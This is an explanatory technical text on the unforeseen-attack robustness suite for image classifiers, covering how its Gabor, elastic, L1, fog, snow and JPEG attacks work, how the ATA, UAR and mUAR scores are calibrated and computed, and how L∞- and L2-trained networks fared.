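A Gabor kernel is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Its formula multiplies a bell curve by a wave:

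$$g(u,v)=e^{-\pi a^2(u^2+v^2)}\cos\big(2\pi F(u\cos\omega+v\sin\omega)\big)$$

Here *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the patch, *a* sets how quickly the patch fades, *F* sets how close together the stripes are, and ω sets their angle. With *a* = 0.1 and *F* = 1/8, the stripes repeat every eight pixels, and the patch fades to 46% of its full strength five pixels from the centre and to 4% ten pixels from the centre.

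*Procedural noise using sparse Gabor convolution* (Lagae, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2009) described how to make textures by scattering such patches over a surface and adding them up. The attack does the same on a photograph. As with snow, it starts from a grid of mostly zeros, and each non-zero entry places one copy of the kernel on the picture. The attacker adjusts the entries. A larger entry makes a stronger patch, and a negative one swaps the light and dark stripes. Where patches overlap, their stripes reinforce or cancel each other, so the result can look like woven cloth or rippled sand.

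Image classifiers may be especially sensitive to Gabor noise. The first layers of trained networks usually contain filters that closely resemble Gabor kernels, so the noise produces strong signals in those layers.

### Elastic warping

The elastic attack leaves the colours of the picture alone and moves its contents. A flow field *V* gives every pixel position (*i*, *j*) a displacement, and the new image takes its value from the displaced position:

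$$x'(i,j)=x\big((i,j)+V(i,j)\big),\qquad V=G*W,\qquad \|W(i,j)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker optimises a raw displacement field *W*. Smoothing it with a Gaussian filter *G* gives *G* \* *W*, in which each displacement is a weighted average of the raw displacements around it. Kang and colleagues used a 25 × 25 filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

Displacements are rarely whole numbers, so the program blends the four nearest pixels. If the pixel at (100, 50) has the displacement (1.5, −0.25), its new value comes from (101.5, 49.75), which is halfway between rows 101 and 102 and three quarters of the way from column 49 to column 50. Suppose the original values are 80 at (101, 49), 120 at (101, 50), 60 at (102, 49) and 100 at (102, 50). Row 101 gives 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 120 = 110, row 102 gives 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 100 = 90, and the new pixel value is their average, 100. A small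 change in the displacement changes the weights slightly, so the attacker gets a usable gradient.

Smoothing makes the result look like a picture seen through uneven glass rather than a scramble of pixels. It also makes random warps weak. If every entry of *W* were +ε or −ε at random, averaging would cancel most of the motion, leaving a typical displacement of only about 9% of ε. To move part of the image by the full distance, the attacker has to make the entries around it all +ε or all −ε. Gradient steps can find such patterns, while random trials almost never do.

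Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced the original version of this attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. They kept the warp smooth by adding a penalty for uneven motion to the attacker's objective. The suite's version instead builds smoothing into the attack and puts a fixed limit on *W*, so a tester can set the size in advance. Kang and colleagues say they added the Gaussian filter because of high-resolution images.

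### L1

An L1 limit caps the sum of all changes to pixel values, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. The May study's limits run from 9,562.5 to 612,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. Turning one black pixel white adds 3 × 255 = 765 to the sum, so the smallest limit allows about a dozen such pixels and the largest allows 800, or 1.6% of a 224 × 224 image.

PGD must project back onto the allowed set after each step. With an L∞ limit this is easy, because each value that leaves its range moves back to the nearest end of it. With an L1 limit, the values share one limit on their total change and each must also stay between black and white, so the nearest permitted point is awkward to compute. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm never leaves the allowed set, so it needs no projection.

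1. Compute the gradient, and sort the image's values by the size of their gradients.
2. Starting from the original image, move the value with the largest gradient all the way to black or white, whichever the gradient favours. Continue down the list until the total runs out, and spend whatever remains on the next value. Call the resulting image *x̂*.
3. Move part of the way from the current image towards *x̂*. At step *t*, the new image is

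$$x^{(t)}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)x^{(t-1)}+\frac{1}{t}\,\hat{x}$$

For example, suppose an image has four values, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale, with gradients of 3, −2, 0.5 and −0.1, and the L1 limit is 1.8. The first value rises from 0.2 to 1, which uses 0.8 of the limit. The second falls from 0.9 to 0, which uses another 0.9 and leaves 0.1. The third can therefore rise only from 0.5 to 0.6, and the fourth stays at 0.4. If the loss were exactly linear, no permitted image would have a higher loss than this *x̂*.

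The current image and *x̂* both lie inside the allowed set, and so does every point on the line between them. Under the formula for step 3, the first iteration replaces the random starting image completely, and after *T* iterations the result is the plain average of all the images *x̂* found along the way. The influence of an unhelpful early *x̂* fades slowly, since the fiftieth iteration moves the image just 2% of the way towards its new target.

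### Why these attacks

Kang and colleagues wanted attacks that are fast, easy to optimise and usable on any set of images. They wanted each attack to keep the content of a picture recognisable and to have a strength that testers can set precisely with ε. They also wanted variety, and argued in the 2020 paper that earlier attacks lacked occlusion (covering parts of the image), spatial similarity (keeping the content but moving it around) and simulated weather. Fog, snow and Gabor noise cover parts of the image, the elastic attack moves its content, and fog and snow imitate weather.

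These requirements ruled out several existing kinds of attack. Some of these use generative models, which are networks that produce new images from a list of numbers. The attacker searches through those numbers for an image that the classifier mislabels. Kang and colleagues object that such attacks are often hard to bound and can be unstable. They are hard to bound partly because limiting the input numbers gives little control over how different the picture will look, or whether it still shows the same object. The tester also needs a good generative model for every new kind of image. *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* adds that some tests were unfair because developers tested a defence on images from the same generative model they had used to train it.

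The case against generative models has weakened since then, because the diffusion models behind today's image generators are far better than the generators of 2019. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) reports using a diffusion model to make adversarial images that are more natural and stronger than those of earlier attacks. Its changes were six times smaller than those of one earlier attack, GA-attack, by LPIPS, which uses the inner activations of a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. Training on the images also improved robustness to attacks outside the training set. But a benchmark still needs a limit that the tester can fix beforehand and apply to every model, and *AdvDiffuser*'s small LPIPS distances were only measured afterwards.

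Kang and colleagues thought that brute-force search, such as trying hundreds of rotations, took too much computation. This is debatable for a rotation combined with a shift. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations, which takes 775 predictions per image. A gradient attack with 200 steps takes about as much work, because it needs 200 predictions and 200 gradient computations. But brute force is infeasible for larger attacks. An elastic field on a 224 × 224 image has two numbers for every pixel, or 100,352 in all, which is too many for a grid search to cover.

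Still, relying on gradients alone can overstate robustness. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model appeared far more robust to rotations under gradient search than under the full grid search. The same could happen with elastic warps, for which no exhaustive search exists to reveal the error.

Finally, physical attacks use eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects to fool classifiers through a camera. These are closest to what a real attacker might do, but Kang and colleagues call them difficult to specify mathematically. It is unclear what ε would mean for a pair of glasses, or how to apply the glasses to each of the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100.

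### Problems with the selection

The claim that earlier attacks lacked all three features is too strong. It would be fairer to say that no earlier collection had these features in fast attacks with a fixed limit. Engstrom and colleagues had already used rotations and shifts, and the elastic attack comes from Xiao and colleagues. Kang and colleagues described it in 2023 as their only attack that was not new. The stickers that fool object classifiers also cover part of a scene. The claim is more accurate for simulated weather, because the fog and snow in ImageNet-C did not depend on the classifier.

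L1 is the oddest choice of the six, because the suite was created in response to researchers' overreliance on Lp limits, and the L1 attack has an Lp limit. The August 2019 correlations had shown that models trained on other distortions rank much the same against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. L1 is hardly unforeseen for a model trained on L∞ or L2 attacks. However, Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model was far less accurate against L1 attacks than against L∞ attacks, so the L1 attack can expose a weakness that L∞ testing misses. It is a reasonable test of whether robustness carries over to similar threats, but a poor one for distant threats.

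JPEG also resembles an Lp attack, because the step from pixels to coefficients is linear apart from the rounding. The attacker still adds a change to the image, with a limit on how much of each wave pattern the change may contain. Gabor noise and fog are similar, since each is a sum of fixed shapes with weights that the attacker chooses. They differ from Lp attacks in the shapes available and in how large the changes may be. Elastic warping is the clearest exception, because its effect on a pixel depends on the rest of the image.

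The 2020 suite may also be unbalanced. In August 2019, models that did well against fog tended to do well against snow and Gabor noise too. The four-attack starting set included only fog from this group, but the 2020 suite includes all three, so a plain average over the suite gives half its weight to attacks that may largely measure the same thing. In their announcement, however, Kang and colleagues named elastic, fog, Gabor and snow as examples of the more diverse attacks that the field needed.

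The simulated fog also differs from real fog, in which the light from an object fades with distance. If real fog lets through 74% of the light from a dog 10 metres away, it lets through only about 5% of the light from a tree at 100 metres. ImageNet photographs don't record distance, so the diamond-square cloud pattern covers near and far objects alike. An attacker can put a thick patch over the dog's head and leave the hills behind it clear, which no real fog would do.

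Later work has simulated weather more realistically. *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* uses physics simulators for rain and snow. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) models snowflakes, rain streaks and fog clouds as particles in three-dimensional space that stay consistent between video frames, and optimises them to mislead programs that estimate motion. Methods that had resisted small pixel changes well were particularly vulnerable to this weather. This supports the suite's main premise, although the task is different from classification. Adding ordinary, unoptimised weather to the training images also made the methods more robust to weather effects, with almost no extra overhead.

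The attacks were also meant to work on any set of images. They do run on small images, but their settings suit large ones. A 25 × 25 smoothing filter covers a small part of a 224 × 224 photograph but more than half of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, where the warp nearly becomes a shift of the whole picture. An 8 × 8 JPEG block spans a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Kang and colleagues wrote in the May study that they believed the elastic and JPEG attacks needed full-resolution images. The 2020 version still gives CIFAR-10 sizes for both, but none for fog, snow or Gabor noise.

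The most common objection is that the distortions are plainly visible, whereas the study of adversarial examples began with changes that people could not see. Heavy Gabor noise, for example, is obvious in a photograph. Kang and colleagues reply that real worst-case inputs are likely to be varied and need not stay within an Lp limit. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found few attackers that needed to hide their changes. Their own concern is whether a person can still tell what the picture shows. They say they looked at attacked images at many distortion sizes and kept the widest range in which people could still recognise the object.

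This reply is convincing in principle, but it depends on where the range ends, and the team's own rules conflict on that point. The May study accepts a largest size at which the images confuse people, whereas the August announcement requires images that people can still recognise. The difference matters most for the strongest attacks. With the elastic attack's smoothing filter, the displacements of two neighbouring pixels can differ by as much as 0.27ε. At ε = 16, the largest elastic size, that is more than four pixels, enough for parts of the picture to fold over one another. If a person could no longer name the object in such an image, a classifier's failure on it would not be an adversarial error by Kang and colleagues' definition. For the 2020 suite, the researchers relied on their own judgement of whether people could recognise the images, and a study with human participants came only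 with the 2023 version.

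## How the 2020 suite sets distortion sizes and scores a model

The 2020 suite measures different attacks on different scales. An elastic attack of size 4 can visibly warp a photograph, while the weakest fog attack has size 128. To combine the attacks in one score, Kang and colleagues needed sizes of each that are about equally hard to resist, and an expected accuracy at each size. They found both by training networks on the attacks.

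### Why one size misleads

Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on L2 attacks with a limit of 9,600, twice the largest L2 size they use for testing, and then attacked it with elastic warps of increasing size. The model seems to resist small warps well, but large ones show that its robustness to L2 attacks has not carried over to elastic attacks.

A likely reason is that a small warp resembles a weak L2 attack. If a sharp edge separates pixels of value 50 from pixels of value 150, moving it by a quarter of a pixel changes one pixel in each row by 25. Moving it by four pixels changes four pixels in each row by 100, which is eight times as large in the L2 norm. A developer could report that L2 training protects against warping after testing only at size 0.25, or that it doesn't after testing only at size 16.

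The choice of distortion size can change how models rank, even for a single L∞ attack. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four small CIFAR-10 networks, each given a different kind of robust training. At a size of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the highest adversarial accuracy, 62%. At 4/255 it had 32%, and two of the others did better. At 8/255 it came last with 8%, while the best network had 27%. Published evaluations on CIFAR-10 use all three sizes.

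Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one distortion size. They recommend plotting a model's error over the whole range of sizes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also argues for these curves, but still describes accuracy at a fixed limit as the standard evaluation.

Testing at several sizes is an imperfect compromise between a single number and the full curve. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of sizes with no size in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every size in the first set and the other does better at every size in the second. Their examples are constructed for the purpose, so the result is a reason to spread the test sizes widely, not to give up testing at several sizes.

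Earlier methods such as DeepFool and CLEVER estimate the average smallest change needed to fool a model. Kang and colleagues object that these methods work only for Lp limits, so they can't measure robustness to fog or warping.

### Measuring how hard an attack is

Kang and colleagues judge the difficulty of an attack by how well a network resists it after training on it. For an attack *A* at size ε, they take a series of networks trained on *A* with different limits ε′ and test them all at size ε. The best result is the Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA):

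$$\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)=\max_{\varepsilon'}\ \mathrm{Acc}\big(A,\varepsilon,M_{A,\varepsilon'}\big)$$

Here Acc(*A*, ε, *M*) is the percentage of test images that model *M* labels correctly under attack *A* at size ε, and *M* with the subscript *A*, ε′ is the network trained on *A* with limit ε′. For L∞ attacks of size 8, for instance, the best of the networks trained with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 has an accuracy of 66.9%. As in the 2019 experiments, the best training limit is often larger than the test size.

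An ATA close to clean accuracy means that training on the attack can almost neutralise it, while an ATA near zero means that even this training doesn't help. All ATA values come from ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet-100 and ResNet-56 networks for CIFAR-10.

### Choosing the six sizes

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 87% on ImageNet-100. The smallest size used, ε_min, is the largest at which a network trained on the attack stays within 3 points of that accuracy. A smaller size would add little, since any network trained on the attack would do about as well at that size as on unaltered images.

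The suite sets its largest distortion size, ε_max, to the smallest size that either lowers the accuracy of a network trained on the attack to below 25% or produces images that confuse people.

Candidate sizes double from the smallest to the largest. For Gabor noise they run from 6.25 to 3,200, which gives ten candidates, but the score uses only six. Choosing the six largest instead of the six smallest would make Gabor noise look like a much stronger attack. To keep the choice of sizes from skewing the results in this way, Kang and colleagues use the L∞ attack as a reference. At its six sizes, from 1 to 32, its ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9. For every other attack, they compute the ATA at each candidate size and keep the six sizes whose ATA values have the smallest total difference from the L∞ values. With ten candidates, there are 210 sets to compare.

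If an attack has seven candidate sizes with ATA values of 85, 84, 83, 80, 70, 40 and 15, the procedure must drop one. Dropping the 15 leaves values that differ from the L∞ values by 79.2 points in total. Dropping the 84 reduces the total to 10.4, the lowest of any choice. The procedure therefore drops one of the easy sizes, which have similar ATA values, and keeps the hard ones.

This explains the gaps in the ImageNet-100 sizes that Kang and colleagues released with their code. The sizes for Gabor noise, for example, jump from 25 to 400.

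| Attack on ImageNet-100 (each size with its ATA in %) | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum of ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (the reference) | 1 (84.6) | 2 (82.1) | 4 (76.2) | 8 (66.9) | 16 (40.1) | 32 (12.9) | 362.8 |
| L1 | 9,562.5 (84.4) | 19,125 (82.7) | 76,500 (76.3) | 153,000 (68.9) | 306,000 (56.4) | 612,000 (36.1) | 404.8 |
| Elastic | 0.25 (85.9) | 0.5 (83.2) | 2 (78.1) | 4 (75.6) | 8 (57.0) | 16 (22.5) | 402.3 |
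| JPEG | 0.0625 (85.0) | 0.125 (83.2) | 0.25 (79.3) | 0.5 (72.8) | 1 (34.8) | 2 (1.1) | 356.2 |
| Fog | 128 (85.8) | 256 (83.8) | 512 (79.0) | 2,048 (68.4) | 4,096 (67.9) | 8,192 (64.7) | 449.6 |
| Snow | 0.0625 (84.0) | 0.125 (81.1) | 0.25 (77.7) | 2 (65.6) | 4 (59.5) | 8 (41.2) | 409.1 |
| Gabor | 6.25 (84.0) | 12.5 (79.8) | 25 (79.8) | 400 (66.2) | 800 (44.7) | 1,600 (14.6) | 369.1 |

Every attack matches L∞ closely at the easy end, but the match is uneven at the hard end. Gabor noise differs from the L∞ values by 13.5 points in total, JPEG by 27.6 and fog by 86.8.

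The rule for the largest size accounts for much of this. At their largest sizes, L1, snow and fog still leave a trained network with well over 25% accuracy. If Kang and colleagues followed their own rule, these three ranges must have ended where the images began to confuse people, which the researchers judged by eye. The range for Gabor noise should have stopped at 1,600, where its ATA is already 14.6, instead of at 3,200. This doesn't affect the score, because the selection left out 3,200.

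### From accuracies to a score

To score a model *M* against one attack, a tester runs the attack at its six sizes, adds up the six accuracies and divides by the sum of the ATA values. The result is the model's Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

A hypothetical model with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 20, 5 and 0, which add up to 225, would have a UAR of 100 × 225/356.2, or about 63, if these were its results against the JPEG attack. If they were its results against fog, its UAR would be 100 × 225/449.6, or about 50. The fog score is lower because training against the attack itself works much better for fog than for JPEG. At the largest JPEG size, even the best specialist labels only 1.1% of images correctly, so an accuracy of 0 there lowers the model's UAR very little.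 At the largest fog size, an accuracy of 0 is 64.7 points below the specialist's.

Dividing one sum by the other also keeps the score stable. If a tester instead divided the accuracies size by size and averaged the six ratios, the invented model would get 47 against JPEG. Raising its accuracy at the largest size from 0 to 2% would lift that average to 77, because the ratio at that size would go from 0 to about 1.8 (2 divided by 1.1). The same change would raise the UAR only from 63.2 to 63.7.

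The mean Unforeseen Attack Robustness (mUAR) is the plain average of a model's UAR over the six held-out attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big]$$

The ATA sum for a given attack is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect how models rank against that attack. It does change how much each attack counts toward the mUAR. An extra point of accuracy against JPEG counts about 26% more than one against fog, and the other four attacks fall in between. A ranking by mUAR will therefore usually be similar to a ranking by average accuracy.

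The published ATA values let a tester score a model with 36 runs, six for each attack, and no adversarial training. Without those values, each research group would have to train its own set of networks on all six attacks.

### What a score near 100 means

A model with a UAR near 100 is about as accurate against an attack as networks trained on it, which Kang and colleagues call a challenging objective, but it may still be wrong much of the time. A model with a UAR of exactly 100 has an average accuracy over the six distortion sizes of 59% against JPEG and 75% against fog.

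The ATA is a slightly higher standard than it sounds because it takes the best network separately at each distortion size. A lightly trained network may set the figure for weak attacks and a heavily trained one for strong attacks, and there may be no single network that matches both. Among the L∞-trained models in the 2020 paper, the best score against L∞ attacks was 89.1.

A model can still score above 100, because ATA is the best result from one architecture and one training method, and a larger network or a better method could beat it. For example, a model with accuracies of 86, 85, 82, 75, 45 and 10 against JPEG would have a UAR of about 108.

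### Weak points of the score

Kang and colleagues recommend the ResNet-50 ATA values for judging every model on ImageNet-100, whatever its architecture. This keeps scores from different papers comparable, but a larger network that is better at everything gets a higher UAR even if it generalises no better to unforeseen attacks than a ResNet-50 does. To separate overall performance from generalisation to unforeseen attacks, a tester would have to train the larger architecture on each attack and compute new ATA values, which the published table was meant to make unnecessary.

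ATA also depends on how well the attack works. Fog sizes of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 have ATA values of 68.4, 67.9 and 64.7, so quadrupling the size lowers ATA by less than 4 points. Networks may be able to learn to classify images through this kind of fog, or training on fog may have produced networks against which the attack's optimiser falls well short of the worst case. In the second case, the true ATA is lower, and the published one makes every other model's fog score too low. Either way, the largest fog sizes are not comparable in difficulty to the largest L∞ sizes, although the calibration was supposed to make them so.

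A tester can also inflate the UAR by accident. The calibration files in the released code give the number of optimisation steps and the step size for each ATA value. A tester who uses fewer steps will tend to measure higher accuracies but still divide them by the same ATA.

Small distortion sizes contribute most to UAR. A model that matches the specialists at the three smallest JPEG sizes but gets every image wrong at the three largest still has a respectable UAR of 69.

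The average over attacks can hide a failure in the same way. A model with a UAR of 60 against five attacks and 0 against the sixth has an mUAR of 50, the same as a model with a UAR of 50 against all six. But an attacker who can choose the sixth attack will always fool the first model.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, built a later benchmark that reports both views. Their competitiveness ratio resembles UAR, in that it divides a model's accuracy by the best accuracy any model could reach against the same attack, which they approximate by adversarial training. One version averages this ratio over all attacks, and another takes the lowest:

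$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

Here *P* is one attack at one strength, acc(*P*) is the model's accuracy against it, and acc\*(*P*) is the best possible accuracy against it. The tests covered 16 defended models and nine types of attack, including the elastic and JPEG attacks of Kang and colleagues, at 20 strengths each. On average the models did reasonably well, but in the worst case all 16 did worse than random guessing.

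A minimum also has a drawback, because a single extreme size can determine it. If the minimum covered the largest JPEG size in the 2020 suite, a model would score 0 for missing the 1.1% of images that a specialist gets right. For the 2020 suite, reporting the six UAR values next to their mean is a simpler remedy and requires no further tests.

### CIFAR-10-UA

CIFAR-10-UA applies the same formulas to CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues started with visually small distortion sizes and doubled them until the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell below 40%. They set this threshold higher than the 25% for ImageNet-100 because CIFAR-10 has 10 classes instead of 100, so a random guess is right 10% of the time instead of 1%.

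| Attack on CIFAR-10 (each size with its ATA in %) | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 (91.0) | 2 (87.8) | 4 (81.6) | 8 (71.3) | 16 (46.5) | 32 (23.1) |
| L2 | 40 (90.1) | 80 (86.4) | 160 (79.6) | 320 (67.3) | 640 (49.9) | 2,560 (17.3) |
| L1 | 195 (92.2) | 390 (90.0) | 780 (83.2) | 1,560 (73.8) | 6,240 (47.4) | 24,960 (35.3) |
| JPEG | 0.03125 (89.7) | 0.0625 (87.0) | 0.125 (83.1) | 0.25 (78.6) | 0.5 (69.7) | 1 (35.4) |
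| Elastic | 0.125 (87.4) | 0.25 (81.3) | 0.5 (72.1) | 1 (58.2) | 2 (45.4) | 8 (27.8) |

The released table also includes a JPEG attack with an L1 limit. The table lacks fog, snow and Gabor noise, three of the six held-out attacks, so it can't be used to compute the full mUAR. The average of the three available UAR values is usable, but it isn't comparable to an mUAR on ImageNet-100 because it leaves out the attacks that cover parts of the image.

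Kang and colleagues had difficulty training networks on L1 and L2 attacks larger than the ones they report, and suspected that the small size of CIFAR-10 images was the reason. The largest elastic size on CIFAR-10 is 8, compared with 16 on ImageNet-100, but it is harsher because it is a quarter of the image's width rather than 7%.

### The rule against training on the six attacks

Kang and colleagues advise developers who want to report an mUAR not to train adversarially on any of the six held-out attacks, since those attacks would then no longer be unforeseen. They encourage training on other attacks, and they allow L∞ and L2 training and any method that involves no attacks.

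The rule's list omits JPEG attacks with L1 or L2 limits, even though they alter the same coefficients as the held-out JPEG attack with an L∞ limit. A developer could train on them and follow the rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

The wording also covers only training. Dai and colleagues apply a stricter rule based on a "knowledge set", the attacks that a developer may use any information about when selecting a model. By that rule, a developer who trains twenty networks on L∞ attacks and publishes the one with the highest mUAR has used the held-out attacks, even though none of the networks trained on them.

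## What the 2020 suite showed about Lp-trained models

In 2020, adversarial training with L∞ attacks was the most popular defence, and Kang and colleagues used their new benchmark mainly to test it. They wanted to know whether a network that resists L∞ attacks also resists attacks its developer did not prepare for, and how both kinds of robustness change as the training attacks get stronger.

### The experiment

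The 2020 evaluation included 48 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet-100 with eight types of attack, namely the six held-out attacks plus L∞ and L2. For L∞ and L2, the six training limits match the six test sizes, from 1 to 32 for L∞ and from 150 to 4,800 for L2. The networks trained on held-out attacks are the specialists used to calculate the ATA values. This section focuses on the twelve trained on L∞ or L2, because the suite's rule allows developers to use those attacks.

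In the August 2019 setup, each network trained for 90 passes over the training set. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, fell by a factor of ten after 30, 60 and 80 passes. The test attacks ran for 200 steps and aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake, so these accuracies are somewhat higher than they would be under untargeted attacks. The specialists were tested with the same kind of attack, so the scores are less affected than the raw accuracies.

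Testing 48 networks against eight attacks at six sizes takes 2,304 runs. At the hour per run that Kang and colleagues had reported in 2019, this is about 2,300 processor-hours, on top of at least 9,200 for training the networks. This much computation probably explains why they used 100 classes instead of 1,000 and repeated only part of the experiment with different random seeds. The repeats differed only slightly. As in 2019, running the attacks for 50 steps gave much the same results.

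Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests*, which lists problems reported with the released code, includes two complaints that results did not match the published ones. One of these also mentions a weak attack. This is thin evidence, since a user's software version or attack settings can shift the results, but it is another reason not to read much into differences of a point or less.

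### Stronger L∞ training

The table gives the results for an ordinary network and the twelve Lp-trained ones. The mUAR does not include the L∞ and L2 columns.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR against L∞ | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
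| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 150 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| L2, ε = 300 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| L2, ε = 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The ordinary network has almost no resistance to L∞ attacks. Its accuracies at the six L∞ sizes add up to about 26 points, compared with 363 for the specialists, which gives it a UAR of 7.3.

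Even very light L∞ training, with a limit of 1, more than doubles the network's mUAR, from 14.0 to 30.7, and lowers its clean accuracy by half a point. With a limit of 4, mUAR reaches 42.3, the highest in the L∞ series, and the total loss in clean accuracy is 2.8 points.

Beyond that limit, the UAR against L∞ continues to rise, to 89.1 at a training limit of 16, while the mUAR stays level at a limit of 8 and then drops. At a limit of 32, the mUAR is 31.8, about the same as at a limit of 1, but clean accuracy is 15 points lower.

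A developer who chose the L∞ training limit by testing only on L∞ attacks would pick 16, which gives the best L∞ score but an mUAR of 37.5, almost 5 points below the mUAR at a limit of 4. With L2 training, the network with the best L2 score (a limit of 2,400) also has the best mUAR, 50.7. A fair comparison between the two methods is therefore 37.5 against 50.7, because choosing the L∞ limit of 4 for its mUAR would mean using the held-out attacks to select a model.

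The L∞ score is also a poor guide for ranking networks. The network with the highest L∞ score comes seventh of the twelve by mUAR, and the one with the second-highest comes tenth. But among the L2-trained networks, the L∞ score and the mUAR rise together up to a limit of 2,400. L∞ attacks are therefore an informative test for networks trained on L2 attacks but a misleading one for those trained on L∞ attacks.

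An L2 test would have revealed the problem in the L∞ series, because the L2 scores of the L∞-trained networks peak at a limit of 4 and then fall, just as the mUAR does. A developer who can run only one extra attack on an L∞-trained network would learn a good deal from L2, though not how the network handles fog.

### Do the networks overfit to L∞ attacks?

Kang and colleagues conclude that heavily trained networks fit L∞ attacks at the expense of generalisation to other attacks. This differs from the overfitting in the 2019 joint-training experiments, because these networks do well on new images under the attack they trained on.

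The mUAR may instead fall simply because clean accuracy does, from 83.9% at a limit of 4 to 70.8% at a limit of 32. Falling clean accuracy may also account for some of the 2019 decline against L1 attacks.

A crude check is to assume that mUAR falls in proportion to clean accuracy. From the peak of 42.3, this predicts 37.6 at a limit of 16, close to the measured 37.5, so lost clean accuracy is enough to account for the whole decline up to that point. At a limit of 32, it predicts 35.7, but the measured value is 31.8, about 4 points lower than lost clean accuracy would explain.

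Low clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the low mUAR of the L∞ network with a limit of 32. The network trained on L2 attacks of up to 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy (68.3% against 70.8%), but its mUAR is 50.5 instead of 31.8. Between the L2 limits of 1,200 and 4,800, clean accuracy falls by 14 points while the mUAR rises by almost 4, because the network gains enough robustness to make up for the loss. No such gain offsets the loss in the L∞ series.

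Clean accuracy also leaves room for scores well above those measured. A network with 70.8% clean accuracy would have an mUAR of about 91, based on the published ATA values, if it matched the specialists at every distortion size where their accuracy is below 70.8% and had 70.8% accuracy at all other sizes.

Comparing single pairs of networks can mislead, because the limits of 32 and 4,800 are both extreme. The next table therefore compares the two methods at equal clean accuracy. For each L∞-trained network, the last column gives the estimated mUAR of an L2-trained network with the same clean accuracy, linearly interpolated between the two nearest networks in the L2 series.

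| L∞ training limit | Clean accuracy (%) | mUAR after L∞ training | Estimated mUAR after L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 36.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 37.5 | 50.6 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 31.8 | 50.6 |

Kang and colleagues say that L∞ training provides less robustness than L2 training. This holds for heavy training, where the difference reaches almost 19 points. With light training, which lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points, the two methods give about the same mUAR.

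The scores against L2 attacks hint at what might make heavy L∞ training special. As the L∞ training limit rises from 4 to 32, these scores fall much faster than clean accuracy does. If the L2 score had fallen in proportion to clean accuracy, it would have gone from 73.6 to about 62, but it fell to 41.9. An L∞ limit of 32 lets every value in the image change by up to 32. Changing them all by 32 gives an L2 norm of about 12,400, more than two and a half times the largest L2 limit in the experiment. An L2 attack of size 2,400 could instead change 1% of the values by about 62 each, which the L∞ limit forbids. Heavy L∞ training therefore exposes a network to very large changes spread across the image, but never to large changes concentrated in a few values.

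The network may then learn a defence that works only against diffuse changes. Tramèr and Boneh found an extreme case on MNIST, where an L∞-trained network ignored pixel values below its training limit. No defence that easy is available for photographs, and nobody has shown that the ImageNet-100 networks do anything similar, so this explanation is a guess.

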